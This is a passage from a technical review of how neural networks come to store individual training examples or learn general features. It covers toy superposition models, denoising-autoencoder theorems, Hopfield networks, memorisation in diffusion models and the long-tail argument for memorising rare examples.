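where θ is the probability that a feature is present, which is 1 − S here. For n = 10,000, ln n is 9.2. By the time the last feature has turned up once, an average feature has turned up about nine times. At five appearances per feature, about 67 of the 10,000 would still be missing.

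Spielman and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to n log n is enough to tell features apart, which matches the minimum for very rare features. Seeing each feature once is not enough. Their reasoning explains why it matters that features appear in different combinations. A blend of two features is active wherever either of them is, apart from chance cancellations, so it occurs in noticeably more examples than a single feature. With enough data, the true features are therefore the sparsest available building blocks.

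I would not put much weight on 9.2 being close to 10, because the toy network receives its features as separate inputs and does not have to unmix them.

The network also represents only five of the 10,000 features, so the switch doesn't require every feature to have appeared. If the threshold were the natural logarithm of the number of features, it would be 6.9 appearances for 1,000 features and 13.8 for a million, but an estimate of "roughly 10" is too coarse to test that.

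A similar threshold appears in a quite different task. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) studies a network that learns to combine pairs of elements from a group, such as hours added on a clock. With M elements there are M² possible pairs. The paper proves that a random sample of order M log M pairs, or roughly log M pairs per element, is enough to keep the generalising features as stable solutions. In the experiments, test accuracy jumped from 0 to 1 near that threshold.

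The recurrence hypothesis fits wider toy networks less well. With more hidden dimensions, Jermyn's curves for different sparsities no longer overlap neatly. The largest feature dimensionality also falls as the training set keeps growing after the switch, which neither hypothesis predicts. Jermyn thought something else might also be involved. This is a serious gap in the explanation, because real networks have far more than two hidden dimensions.

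### Examples that appear more than once

In all these experiments, each example occurred once in the training set, whereas real datasets contain many duplicates. At the original authors' suggestion, Jermyn tried repeating some examples. Two or three copies made no difference, but with more copies the networks learned a mixture of examples and features.

In one run with 30,000 examples, a single example appeared five times. The network represented it at one corner of the pentagon, with four generalising features at the others. The repeated example displaced a fifth feature that the network would normally have represented, even though that feature occurred in about 30 examples, the average for a dataset of this size.

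Jermyn explains this by comparing how much training error each choice removes. Let a be the error from leaving out one active input.

- A feature occurs T(1 − S) times, so representing it perfectly saves a·T(1 − S).
- An example has n(1 − S) active inputs, so storing it perfectly, when it appears R times, saves a·R·n(1 − S).

Storing the example saves more when

R·n(1 − S) > T(1 − S), or R > T/n.

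In the run above, five copies of the example with ten active inputs each make 50 inputs to rebuild, compared with 30 for the feature. The network stores the example instead of the feature because one direction can rebuild all ten of the example's active inputs at once.

The argument ignores constant factors, so the real boundary should be R = c·T/n for some constant c. Jermyn tested this by training networks on datasets that each contained one repeated example and were large enough for features to form. An example counted as stored if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1 per cent, which is a rough test. At larger values of T/n, the boundary followed the line R = 0.4·T/n. With 10,000 features and 200,000 examples, for instance, this puts the boundary at eight copies. A constant below 1 is plausible because the network represents a feature, whose strength varies, less accurately than a stored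 example, so representing the feature reduces the loss by less than the argument assumes.

When T/n was small, the networks needed more than the T/n copies the rule predicts. For 30,000 examples, the fitted line gives 1.2, so two copies should be enough, but Jermyn saw no effect from two or three. The results are also noisy, perhaps because networks with two hidden dimensions are hard to train. Henighan and colleagues sometimes found their examples on two circles of different sizes that training had failed to merge.

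According to the algebra, the rule does not depend on sparsity, but the experiment does not test this. Jermyn used two set-ups, one with n = 10,000 and S = 0.999 and the other with n = 1,000 and S = 0.99. Both have ten active inputs per example, so T/n is always a tenth of T(1 − S). The results would also fit a rule in which the number of copies depends on how often features recur.

The two accounts of the switch can give different predictions. On the fitted line, ordinary, unrepeated examples (R = 1) stop being worth storing at T = 2.5n. That is 25,000 examples in the standard set-up, close to the 20,000 at which Jermyn's features appeared. But this threshold depends on n and not on sparsity, and the recurrence test showed the reverse. The line is also least reliable in the range that includes R = 1. Varying n and S separately, so that the number of active inputs changes, would show which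 account is better.

When several examples were repeated, each displaced one feature. When more than five were repeated, the network stored five of them and no features. Lack of room cannot fully explain this, because the same two dimensions hold polygons with 30 corners when the training set is small.

Near the boundary, some networks stored a repeated example early in training and later dropped it. In the disordered range without repeats, some networks trained on 10,000 examples briefly learned generalising features but had lost them by the end. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that, at intermediate diversity of training data, transformers (the design behind most language models) also generalised for a while and then overfitted. Jermyn's rule compares only the final savings, so it cannot predict these changes during training.

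The rule is at least directionally correct for language models. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole et al., 2025) found that memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus.

Chris Olah, replying to comments on LessWrong, took the repeated examples to show that data-point features and generalising features can exist side by side. This is an important change to the theory because it makes memorising a property of particular directions rather than of the whole network. It also makes stored examples harder to identify. If a stored example occupies one corner of a pentagon, the features on either side can together produce the same direction, and someone looking only at the direction could mistake that combination for the example. Olah said that distinguishing the two requires understanding the superposition.

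### The case for storing examples

The recurrence result also bears on the objection that storing examples is the simpler hypothesis when there are fewer training examples than inputs (T < n). The commenter who raised the objection admitted that data-point features look suspicious, because nothing the network learns from one example helps with another. But input features have the same defect when the examples hardly overlap, as with 30 training examples, where only about 296 of the 10,000 inputs occur at all.

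The commenter also considered whether the network's design favours the input features. The network compresses inputs with W and reconstructs them with W's transpose, so it can use a different set of features as easily only if a rotation maps the input features to that set. Perpendicular examples of length one meet this condition, and the examples in small training sets nearly do.

Olah replied that only the generalising features do better than random on new data. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because another process could produce the same 30 examples and then continue differently. Olah also pointed to a deeper duality between the two descriptions in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022). The paper's model reproduces a pattern in which increasing either the number of parameters or the amount of data improves performance until the other becomes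 the bottleneck.

According to the recurrence hypothesis, evidence for the 10,000 features first appears when they start to recur in different combinations. Jermyn's experiments suggest that the network begins to use the features at about that point.

### Whether a recurring passage is a feature

A second commenter questioned the word "memorisation". Olah had said that language models ought to be able to recite the US constitution, Shakespeare and the Bible. The commenter replied that a Bible verse occurs in many documents, so a new document has a real chance of containing it. Learning the verse is therefore like learning a common sequence of two or three words, which nobody would call overfitting. On this view, memorisation should mean learning ways in which the training set differs from its source, such as a string that occurs in one training document and would almost never occur in another.

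Olah used the word "memorisation" more neutrally, to describe a model continuing a long quotation word for word. The simplest mechanism Olah could imagine is a feature that activates when the preceding tokens match one exact pattern and predicts the next token. It resembles a data-point feature because it is so specific, even if the passage is common. Olah also mentioned the spam that websites publish to climb search rankings. Models memorise it because it recurs, which one might well call overfitting, although the repetition is a property of the data.

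A third commenter suggested that the two views lie on a scale. At one end is the counterfactual definition, which tests the effect of removing a single document. If there are many near-copies, the test can instead remove every document that contains a certain sentence. It could also remove every document about frogs, including those that never use the word, but it would then be measuring generalisation. The commenter proposed calling a model's performance memorisation when a very simple rule picks out the documents whose removal ruins it, with some limit on how many documents the rule may remove.

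Jermyn's repeated example suggests why the dispute is hard to settle by looking only inside a network. Jermyn added the copies only to the training set, so storing the example is useless on new data. If the data source had produced that example once in every 6,000 draws, the training set could have been identical, but new data would also contain the example, and the same direction in the network would count as a generalising feature.

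Passages in real corpora are also hard to separate from similar text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could produce exactly from the first. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences. Some of those it completed had near-duplicates in the remaining data, some shared shorter stretches with other documents, and some followed a predictable pattern such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

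Cooper and colleagues disagree that such results make recitation an unreliable sign of memorisation. They count a near-duplicate as training data because the model was trained on the content, so they consider part of the 40 per cent ordinary memorisation. They agree that producing a passage proves little without a comparison. Using prompts optimised to elicit it, they got Llama 2 13B to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about the shots you don't take. The same procedure also produced a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

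A Bible verse would probably pass the comparison with unseen text that Cooper and colleagues recommend, because a model gives it a far higher probability than an unfamiliar verse in the same style. Passing would show that the model has stored the wording, which both sides of the LessWrong exchange already accept. They disagree only about whether to call the result a feature of the data.

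## Proofs that a network can store examples or structure

The toy experiments show that training can produce data-point features in one small network design. A proof can also give the exact weights of a solution and the conditions under which it exists. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves such results for a small network that removes noise from its input. Depending on the data, the network's weights can hold copies of training examples, general structure, or both.

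They studied denoising because diffusion models, the dominant type of image generator, work by learning to recover clean images from noisy ones. To generate an image, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The denoiser with the lowest possible training error outputs a weighted average of the training images, and when little noise remains, nearly all the weight is on the image nearest to the noisy input. A generator that used this denoiser would only reproduce its training set. Real generators mostly produce new images, so their denoisers must fall short of this optimum in some useful way.

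### Three solutions from one theorem

The network has one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ᵀx)

Column i of W₁ is the pattern that hidden neuron i responds to, and column i of W₂ is what that neuron adds to the output. Training minimises the squared distance between a clean example and the network's output for a noisy copy of it, plus a weight decay penalty of strength λ. The noise has standard deviation σ in every direction.

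The theorem assumes that the training examples form clusters that meet two conditions, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call separability:

- Every example is close to the mean of its cluster. The distance is at most α times the length of the mean.
- The means of any two clusters point partly away from each other. The cosine of the angle between them is at most β, which is a negative number.

If the clusters are tight enough, each example switches on its own cluster's neurons and no others. As long as the noise is too weak to change this, the network is linear within each cluster, and training splits into a separate linear problem for each, with a known solution. The proof shows that the full network has a local minimum (a setting of the weights that no small change improves) close to these solutions combined.

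In this solution W₁ and W₂ are equal, and the columns for each cluster span its main directions, the ones along which its examples extend furthest. Take one such direction in a cluster of n_k examples, and let e be the sum of their squared extents along it. With n training examples in total, the weights along this direction have length

s = √((e − nλ) / (e + n_kσ²))

When data are scarce and there are at least as many neurons as examples, every example can be its own cluster. A single example has only one direction, so its column is a scaled copy of the example. Any spare neurons have zero weights.

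When data are abundant and there are far fewer neurons than examples, each cluster has many members. The cluster's columns then span its average and the main ways its members differ from that average. The part of the test error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n_k.

A cluster of identical copies still has only one direction, so one column stores the repeated example, while the columns for well-sampled clusters in the same network hold general structure.

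One formula therefore covers both storing and generalising. When a cluster has only one distinct member, storing the cluster's structure means storing that example. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' complaint that the original theory separated the two kinds of feature too sharply.

When neurons are scarce, the formula also shows how often an example must be repeated for storing it to reduce error as much as representing a direction shared by a cluster. Without weight decay, representing a direction lowers the total squared error by e²/(e + n_kσ²). For R copies of an example of length one, this is R/(1 + σ²). Suppose σ is 0.2 and a cluster has 1,000 examples of length one, with 2 per cent of their total squared length along some direction. Then e is 20, and representing the direction lowers the error by about 6.7, the same as storing an example that appears seven times. Jermyn found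 a similar trade-off in the toy network. But the theorem allows any division of neurons among the clusters, so the calculation shows which solution has lower error, not which one training will reach.

Weight decay also sets a minimum for e, because the solution includes a direction only if e is greater than nλ. An unrepeated example of length one has e = 1, so it disappears once nλ reaches 1.

### A worked example with three neurons

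Take three examples of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

x₁ = (1, 0), x₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), x₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The inner product of any two examples is −0.5, so they are separable. With noise of 0.2 and no weight decay, each column is its example multiplied by √(1/1.04), or about 0.98.

If the input is x₁ without noise, the first neuron has an activation of 0.98. The other two receive −0.49, which the ReLU turns into zero. The output is 0.98 × 0.98 × x₁, or about 0.96x₁, which is slightly too short.

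With noise, the network removes everything at right angles to x₁ and lets through the part along x₁, multiplied by 0.96. The expected squared error therefore has two parts:

- shortening: (1 − 0.9615)² ≈ 0.0015
- remaining noise: 0.9615² × 0.04 ≈ 0.0370

The total is 0.0385, which equals σ²/(1 + σ²). A network that returned its input unchanged would have an error of 0.08, since each of the two dimensions contributes 0.04. In 1,000 dimensions its error would be 40, while that of the network with stored examples would still be 0.0385, so storing examples is a very effective way to remove noise from them.

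This calculation ignores neurons that fire by mistake. The second neuron does this when the noise along x₂ exceeds 0.5 (2.5 standard deviations), which happens about 0.6 per cent of the time. Including these cases raises the error only to about 0.0388.

### Storage without superposition

The theorem proves that a network can store examples, but not the more distinctive claim of Henighan and colleagues that a network stores them in superposition. In the worked example, the hidden vectors are (0.98, 0, 0), (0, 0.98, 0) and (0, 0, 0.98). They are at right angles, so each example has a dimensionality of 1, compared with 2/T in the toy network. The worked example's network uses one neuron per stored example, which makes it the inefficient lookup table that superposition was supposed to improve on.

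The separability condition also limits how many examples the theorem can cover, because at most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can all have negative inner products with one another. To prove this, we can choose one vector and subtract from each of the others its component along the chosen one. These components all point in the same direction, so subtracting them makes the inner products among the other vectors even more negative. Those vectors now lie in a space with one dimension fewer, so each extra dimension allows at most one more vector. A line allows two and a plane allows three, which the worked example already has. The toy network can exceed this limit because its biases can cancel positive overlaps.

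Even within the limit, the separation shrinks quickly as examples are added. The average inner product between pairs of n vectors of length one cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 examples. With noise of 0.2, each of the 99 wrong neurons would fire about 48 per cent of the time. Real images are much longer vectors, so the same noise is relatively weaker. Zhang, Li and colleagues found stored faces with noise as high as 5, though the copies were less perfect.

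Ordinary photographs don't meet the condition, because two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 can't have a negative inner product. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a memorising network on overlapping images, its columns were roughly a set of perpendicular directions spanning the same space as the images. The network still depended on its particular training set, but it no longer had one column for each image. This is a problem for finding data-point features by inspecting single neurons, since real images overlap.

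Another limit is that the theorem only proves that these solutions are local minima, and there are many others. For example, two neurons can replace one without changing the output. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that optimisers such as Adam favour the solution with one neuron per example, and in their tests RMSprop, Adam and AdamW all reached it.

For those tests, Zhang, Li and colleagues chose five clearly separable portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The trained columns looked like the five faces. With 10,000 portraits, which do not meet the separability condition, the columns captured general properties of the collection, and the network generated new faces. They also tested the abundant-data case on two artificial clusters of 5,000 points each. A network with 50 neurons learned 25 main directions for each cluster, close to the calculated solution.

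### Concentrated activations in image generators

If a large image generator stores some of its training images in this way, a memorised image should strongly activate a few neurons, while a new image should activate many neurons more evenly. Zhang, Li and colleagues looked for this difference in three diffusion models: the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion transformer (DiT) trained on part of ImageNet, and EDM trained on CIFAR10.

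Their test adds a little noise to a generated image, passes it through the model without a text prompt, and measures the standard deviation of the activations at one layer. A high value counts as a sign of memorisation. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a memorised image scores higher than a new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | AUROC | Memorised images detected at 1% false alarms | Detected by an earlier method that also needs no prompt |
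|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| DiT | 0.995 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| EDM | 0.998 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

On Stable Diffusion, the best earlier method that uses the prompt did equally well, with an AUROC of 0.986 and the same detection rate.

The selection of images probably made the task easier. For DiT and EDM, Zhang, Li and colleagues counted an image as memorised if its similarity to the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, which left out the ambiguous cases. For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts already known to produce either copies or new images. The EDM test had only 100 images of each kind, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one image.

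A high standard deviation could also mean that all the activations are larger, not that a few neurons dominate. Zhang, Li and colleagues report similar results with other measures, including one that does not change when all activations grow by the same factor, so the activations do seem to be more concentrated. But to show that the active neurons are specific to one image, one would also have to check that they stay inactive on other images, including similar ones.

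The Jacobian, a table of how each output changes when each input changes slightly, provides more direct evidence. Near a memorised image in Stable Diffusion or EDM, only a few directions of change had much effect, and the strongest resembled the image itself, as a stored column would produce. Near new images, the directions reflected broader structure. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a large model behaves like their small network in each local region, storing examples in some regions and generalising in others.

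They also tried to change the style of generated images by adding a fixed vector to the activations. As they increased the vector's strength, new images changed gradually, while memorised ones hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly. They show this with a few pictures, which illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

### A memory network that switches from examples to features

The networks so far learn their weights by gradual training, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the optimiser. In a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory, a fixed formula sets the weights. The network has N neurons, each either +1 or −1. To store P patterns, the formula makes the connection between neurons i and j

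J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j

where the sum runs over the patterns and ξ_i is the value of neuron i in a pattern. Two neurons that usually have the same value get a positive connection. To recall a pattern, one sets the neurons to a damaged version of it, and each neuron then repeatedly takes the sign of the weighted sum of the others. If the network returns to the original pattern, that pattern is an attractor. For random patterns this works until P reaches about 0.138N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Above that number, recall fails for all of them.

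Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, gave the patterns a hidden structure. They generated D random features, each a list of N values of +1 or −1, and made every example by adding the features with random coefficients and taking the signs. The formula for the connections uses only the examples. If D is below about 0.138N, adding examples takes the network through three phases:

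1. With few examples, the examples are attractors.
2. With more, the attractors have nothing to do with either the examples or the features, much as the toy network has a disordered middle range.
3. With enough examples, the features become attractors, although nobody has stored them.

The features emerge because of averaging. Each example contributes products of features with random coefficients. Over many examples, the products of two different features cancel, while the products of each feature with itself add up. The average of ξ_i ξ_j approaches

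(2/π) · (1/D) Σ f_i f_j

where the sum now runs over the features. Apart from the overall scale, which does not affect the signs, these are the connections that the network would have if someone had stored the D features directly. The limit of 0.138N then applies to the number of features, so a network of 1,000 neurons can hold up to 138 features however many examples it receives. Near this limit, the number of examples needed to reach the third phase grows without bound.

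Negri and colleagues calculated this result with the replica method, a standard technique of statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, so it is not a strict proof. Simulations agree well with the calculated boundary for features. For stored examples, the calculation gives a negative entropy, which is impossible for neurons with two states, so the boundary for examples needs some correction. The order of the phases is still clear in simulations, and it shows that a switch from examples to features needs neither gradient descent nor weight decay.

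Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, simulated networks of 32,000 neurons storing examples that each combined only a few features. As the number of examples grew, the training examples stopped being attractors, as expected, but became stable again once there were many more. At about the same point, new examples built from the same features also became stable.

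Kalaj and colleagues explain this through mixtures. A Hopfield network that stores separate patterns also tends to make combinations of three, five or seven of them stable. These mixtures are normally unwanted because they aren't among the patterns the network was meant to store. But when the stored patterns are features, the examples are themselves combinations of them. With 100 features there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three and give each a plus or minus sign, and the network can recognise such combinations without having seen them.

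A training example can therefore be stable without being memorised. When the training set is small, an example is stable because the network stored it. When the training set is very large, the example would be stable even if it had been left out, so the network has not memorised it by the counterfactual definition. Testing recall only on training examples cannot distinguish the two cases.

The Hopfield results also complicate the idea that a feature has to appear about ten times. Kalaj and colleagues found that the point at which features become attractors hardly depends on how many features each example combines. Raising that number from three to seven makes every feature appear 2.3 times as often, but each appearance is weaker. An example made from three features agrees with each of them on 75 per cent of the neurons, while one made from seven agrees on only 66 per cent. The connections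 depend on the square of this overlap, and the two effects almost cancel. In Jermyn's toy networks, by contrast, the switch followed the number of appearances, even though scaling every example to length one also weakened the features in denser examples. The switch may therefore have different causes in the two models.

"Learning" a feature here means only that the network returns to it from a nearby starting point. From a random starting point, the network usually ends up somewhere unrelated. The ranges over which it stores examples or generalises also depend on the formula for the connections. *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings (2025)* reports larger ranges of both with a different rule on the same kind of data. In *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues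 (2026) designed a rule that recovers underlying concepts from a limited number of noisy examples by correcting for the correlations expected in the whole population instead of those in the particular training set.

### Spurious images

In memory networks, a "spurious state" is an attractor that is not one of the stored patterns. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, found such states in diffusion models at the boundary between copying and generalising.

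A spurious state can arise with only two training images. At noise level s, the ideal denoiser models the data as two round clouds of width s, one centred on each image. If the images are more than 2s apart, the combined density has two peaks and a noisy input moves towards one of them. If they are closer, the peaks merge into one at the midpoint, which matches neither image. With an ideal denoiser, the peaks separate again as the noise falls to zero, so the final output is still a training image. A network can therefore produce a spurious final image only if it has not learned the ideal solution exactly.

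To detect spurious images, Pham and colleagues generated four times as many images as were in the training set. They classified each generated image by its nearest neighbours:

- An image is memorised if it nearly matches a training image.
- It is spurious if it matches no training image but nearly matches another generated image.
- It is generalised if it matches neither.

The reasoning is that a model is very unlikely to produce the same new image twice unless something draws it there.

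They trained models on 38 dataset sizes for each of four image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs and churches. In all four, the share of memorised images fell as the dataset grew, while the share of generalised images rose. Spurious images were most common during this change, which for the colour photographs in CIFAR10 was between roughly 2,000 and 16,000 training images. One spurious image from the clothing collection, which the model produced repeatedly, was a shirt with a single sleeve, although the training set had shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

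Pham and colleagues also measured how much noise they could add to an image before the model failed to return to it. Memorised images tolerated the most noise, spurious ones less, and generalised ones very little. This supports the idea that spurious images are real attractors. The exact share of each type is less certain, because they chose the thresholds for a "match" by inspecting the images and the distribution of distances for each dataset size. An exhaustive search was impractical in Stable Diffusion, so they show only a few handpicked candidates, such as a room that resembles a training image but has a different rug and curtains.

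Spurious images do not fit neatly into a theory with only two kinds of feature. A one-sleeved shirt is neither a training example nor a useful general property of shirts. It may be a mixture of stored examples, as in a Hopfield network, but Pham and colleagues point out that a spurious state need not be a mixture. They did not examine the features inside the models that produced these images.

### Copying only part of an example

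*TACO (2026)* distinguishes global memorisation, in which a generator reproduces a whole training image, from local memorisation, in which it reproduces one region while the rest varies. A test that compares whole images can miss local memorisation. Each stored column in the theorem of Zhang, Li and colleagues contains an entire example, so it cannot directly account for local memorisation, where the stored unit may be smaller.

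Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, measured partial copying in artificial data, where they could list every valid piece. Each string has 16 symbols and is built by a hierarchy of rules that expand each symbol at one level into two at the next. The rules allow about 6.4 billion strings, and the training set had 20,000.

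A model that has learned the rules will sometimes produce a piece from the training set by chance. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this. If a fraction f of all valid pieces occurs in the training set, and N_c of the N_g valid pieces that the model generates are among them, the degree of partial memorisation is

λ = (N_c − N_g·f) / (N_g(1 − f))

(This λ is unrelated to weight decay.) Suppose the training set contains 20 per cent of the valid pieces, and 360 of 1,000 generated pieces are among them. Chance accounts for 200 of the 1,000, which leaves 160 matches among the other 800 pieces, so λ is 160/800, or 0.2. The model behaves as if it copied a fifth of its pieces and drew the rest at random from all valid pieces. The measure counts any excess over chance as copying, even if it has another cause.

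The models began to overproduce common pieces before they copied whole strings. The first whole strings they copied were mostly made of common pieces, even though no string occurred twice in the training set. Removing duplicate examples is therefore not enough to prevent copying. This result does not necessarily contradict the theorem, in which isolated examples get their own columns and crowded clusters get general ones, because the theorem's clusters are not based on parts, and a string can be unique as a whole even when all its parts are common.

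A diffusion model can also copy features of its training images while rarely reproducing a whole image. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained models on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale portraits from CelebA and had them generate images from the same starting noise. Early in training, two models with no training images in common produced nearly identical faces. Later the faces diverged, and some took on features of the nearest portraits in their own training sets, while the error on unseen images was still falling. Fewer than one in a thousand generated images were copies by a standard test, which counts an image as a copy if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

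Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found a related bias in larger models trained on ImageNet. They stopped generating an image partway and compared the model's current estimate of the finished image with the most similar training images and the most similar unseen images. The estimates were closer to the training images, and the difference grew with longer training and larger models. The estimates did not become less similar to unseen images, so the models were not simply getting worse at generalising.

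Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how this bias relates to copying in finished images. The bias may not involve data-point features at all, because it could come from many generalising features that are each slightly wrong in a way that favours the training set, with no feature specific to any one example.

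## Solvable models of learning a rule and its exceptions together

Ordinary image classifiers generalise well and still fit nearly all their training examples, including odd and mislabelled ones. It isn't obvious what a network that has already found the general structure gains by also storing these examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that the gain can be large, because on many kinds of data a network can't reach the best achievable accuracy without storing them.

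### The value of an example seen once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide by species, viewpoint and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of the data (the "long tail"). Feldman assumes that a learner can't reliably label members of a subpopulation until it has seen at least one of them.

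Suppose there are 10,000 training photographs and two kinds of rare subpopulation. A thousand subpopulations each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and 100,000 others each have a frequency of 1 in a million, so each kind accounts for a tenth of all photographs. About 368 of the more frequent subpopulations will appear exactly once in the training set, as will about 990 of the rarer ones. The 990 examples from the rarer subpopulations are almost useless because those subpopulations will hardly ever appear again, but the learner can't distinguish them from the other 368. If it ignores all 1,358 examples and gets their subpopulations wrong, its error on new photographs rises by 3.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 368.

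Feldman's theorem makes this exact for a simplified problem without label noise:

error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

τ = E[f²(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[f(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here n is the number of training examples, f is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages run over subpopulations. τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once, which is about 0.28/n in the example above. Feldman also worked out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, in which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error. With ten classes, the best achievable error is about 15 per cent, and not fitting these examples adds about 7 percentage points.

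The argument also covers some mislabelled examples. If a learner sees only one example from a subpopulation, it should trust the given label when that label is more likely to be correct than any other label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. But storing a wrong label can do harm when the example comes from a common subpopulation, where the other members reveal the correct label.

This argument doesn't favour data-point features in the strict sense, because storing one photograph of a rare bird improves accuracy only if what the network stores also responds to other photographs of that bird. Feldman calls this condition coupling. The argument therefore predicts features that a network learns from one example but that also respond to a few similar ones. Many of these features will never help with another example, but there is no way to tell in advance which ones.

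### Tests of the long-tail argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in image classifiers. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images. From these networks they calculated a counterfactual memorisation score for every training image and estimated its influence on every test image, meaning how much it changed the accuracy on that image.

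About 32 per cent of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but it is evidence against the idea that memorised examples are mostly junk.

The theory also predicts that individual memorised examples help with individual test examples. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. In most pairs the two images looked alike, and most of the test images depended on only one training image. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on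 the matching test images fell from 72 to 45 per cent. That drop accounted for almost all the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent.

Only some of this comes from how people collected the datasets. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, but more than 80 per cent of the influences were below 0.4.

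Later work mostly supports the argument but also shows its limits. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that on three language tasks, removing the most memorised examples hurt performance more than removing random ones. *SoK* (2023), a survey, emphasises that a high memorisation score doesn't separate useful rare examples from mislabelled or low-quality ones. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), describes an information-theoretic proof that learners must memorise single examples in certain settings, but finds it unclear how closely those settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation also helps because a model can combine rare things it has memorised.

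### Benign overfitting

A model can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. The overview *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the usual explanation, in which the model learns both the common structure and the exceptions, but each exception distorts predictions only near that exception. Storing an exception can even keep the rule accurate, because the model no longer has to change the rule to fit it.

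Feldman objected that this doesn't explain why the best classifiers memorise. In the problems where theorists had proved overfitting harmless, some method that ignores the noise does at least as well.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) avoids the objection by making recall part of the task. A language model should give "jumped" as the past tense of "jump", but it should also give "went" as the past tense of "go" and Paris as the capital of France. No rule supplies the last two answers, so the model has to store them.

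In this model, each input x is a list of d random numbers. A hidden vector w⋆ defines the rule, which gives the label +1 if w⋆·x is positive and −1 otherwise. Each training example has probability ε of being a "fact", which means a coin toss decides its label instead. Half the coin tosses agree with the rule, so 5 per cent of the training labels contradict it when ε = 0.1. The training data don't mark which examples are facts.

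Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The test error is the learner's error on new inputs labelled by the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts whose labels the learner gets wrong when it sees them again. Guessing gives 50 per cent on both. During training the facts are ordinary label noise, and memorising them counts as success only because of how the learner is scored.

### A private feature for every example

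The learners in this model are kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing an input with every training example:

f(x) = Σ w_i K(x, x_i)

The kernel K measures similarity between inputs, and training sets the weights w_i. An extremely wide network with one hidden layer behaves this way if training changes only the output weights and leaves the hidden layer's weights at their random starting values. The network's activation function, such as the ReLU or the smooth S-shaped function erf, determines the kernel.

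The kernels here depend only on ρ = x·x_i/d. For two different random inputs in many dimensions, ρ is close to 0. For an input compared with itself, it is 1. The theory therefore needs to know the kernel only near these two values:

- Between different inputs, K ≈ K(0) + μ₁²ρ, where μ₁² is the slope of the kernel at zero.
- Between an input and itself, K = K(0) + μ₁² + μ⋆², where μ⋆² is whatever the straight line leaves out.

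The constant K(0) has no effect in this problem. The μ₁ part is an ordinary linear model, which can learn the rule. The μ⋆ part contributes only when the kernel compares an input with itself. The kernel therefore behaves as if the model had one extra feature for each training example, active on that example and inactive on every other input. These are data-point features in the strictest sense, and they exist alongside the features that carry the rule, much as stored and general columns can coexist in the autoencoder theorem. But the model doesn't need superposition to represent them, because the kernel corresponds to a network with far more neurons than examples. In narrower networks of the same type, perfect recall is possible only above a certain width.

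A little algebra shows how the two parts divide the work. With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, the trained weights satisfy

y_i = g(x_i) + μ⋆²w_i + λw_i

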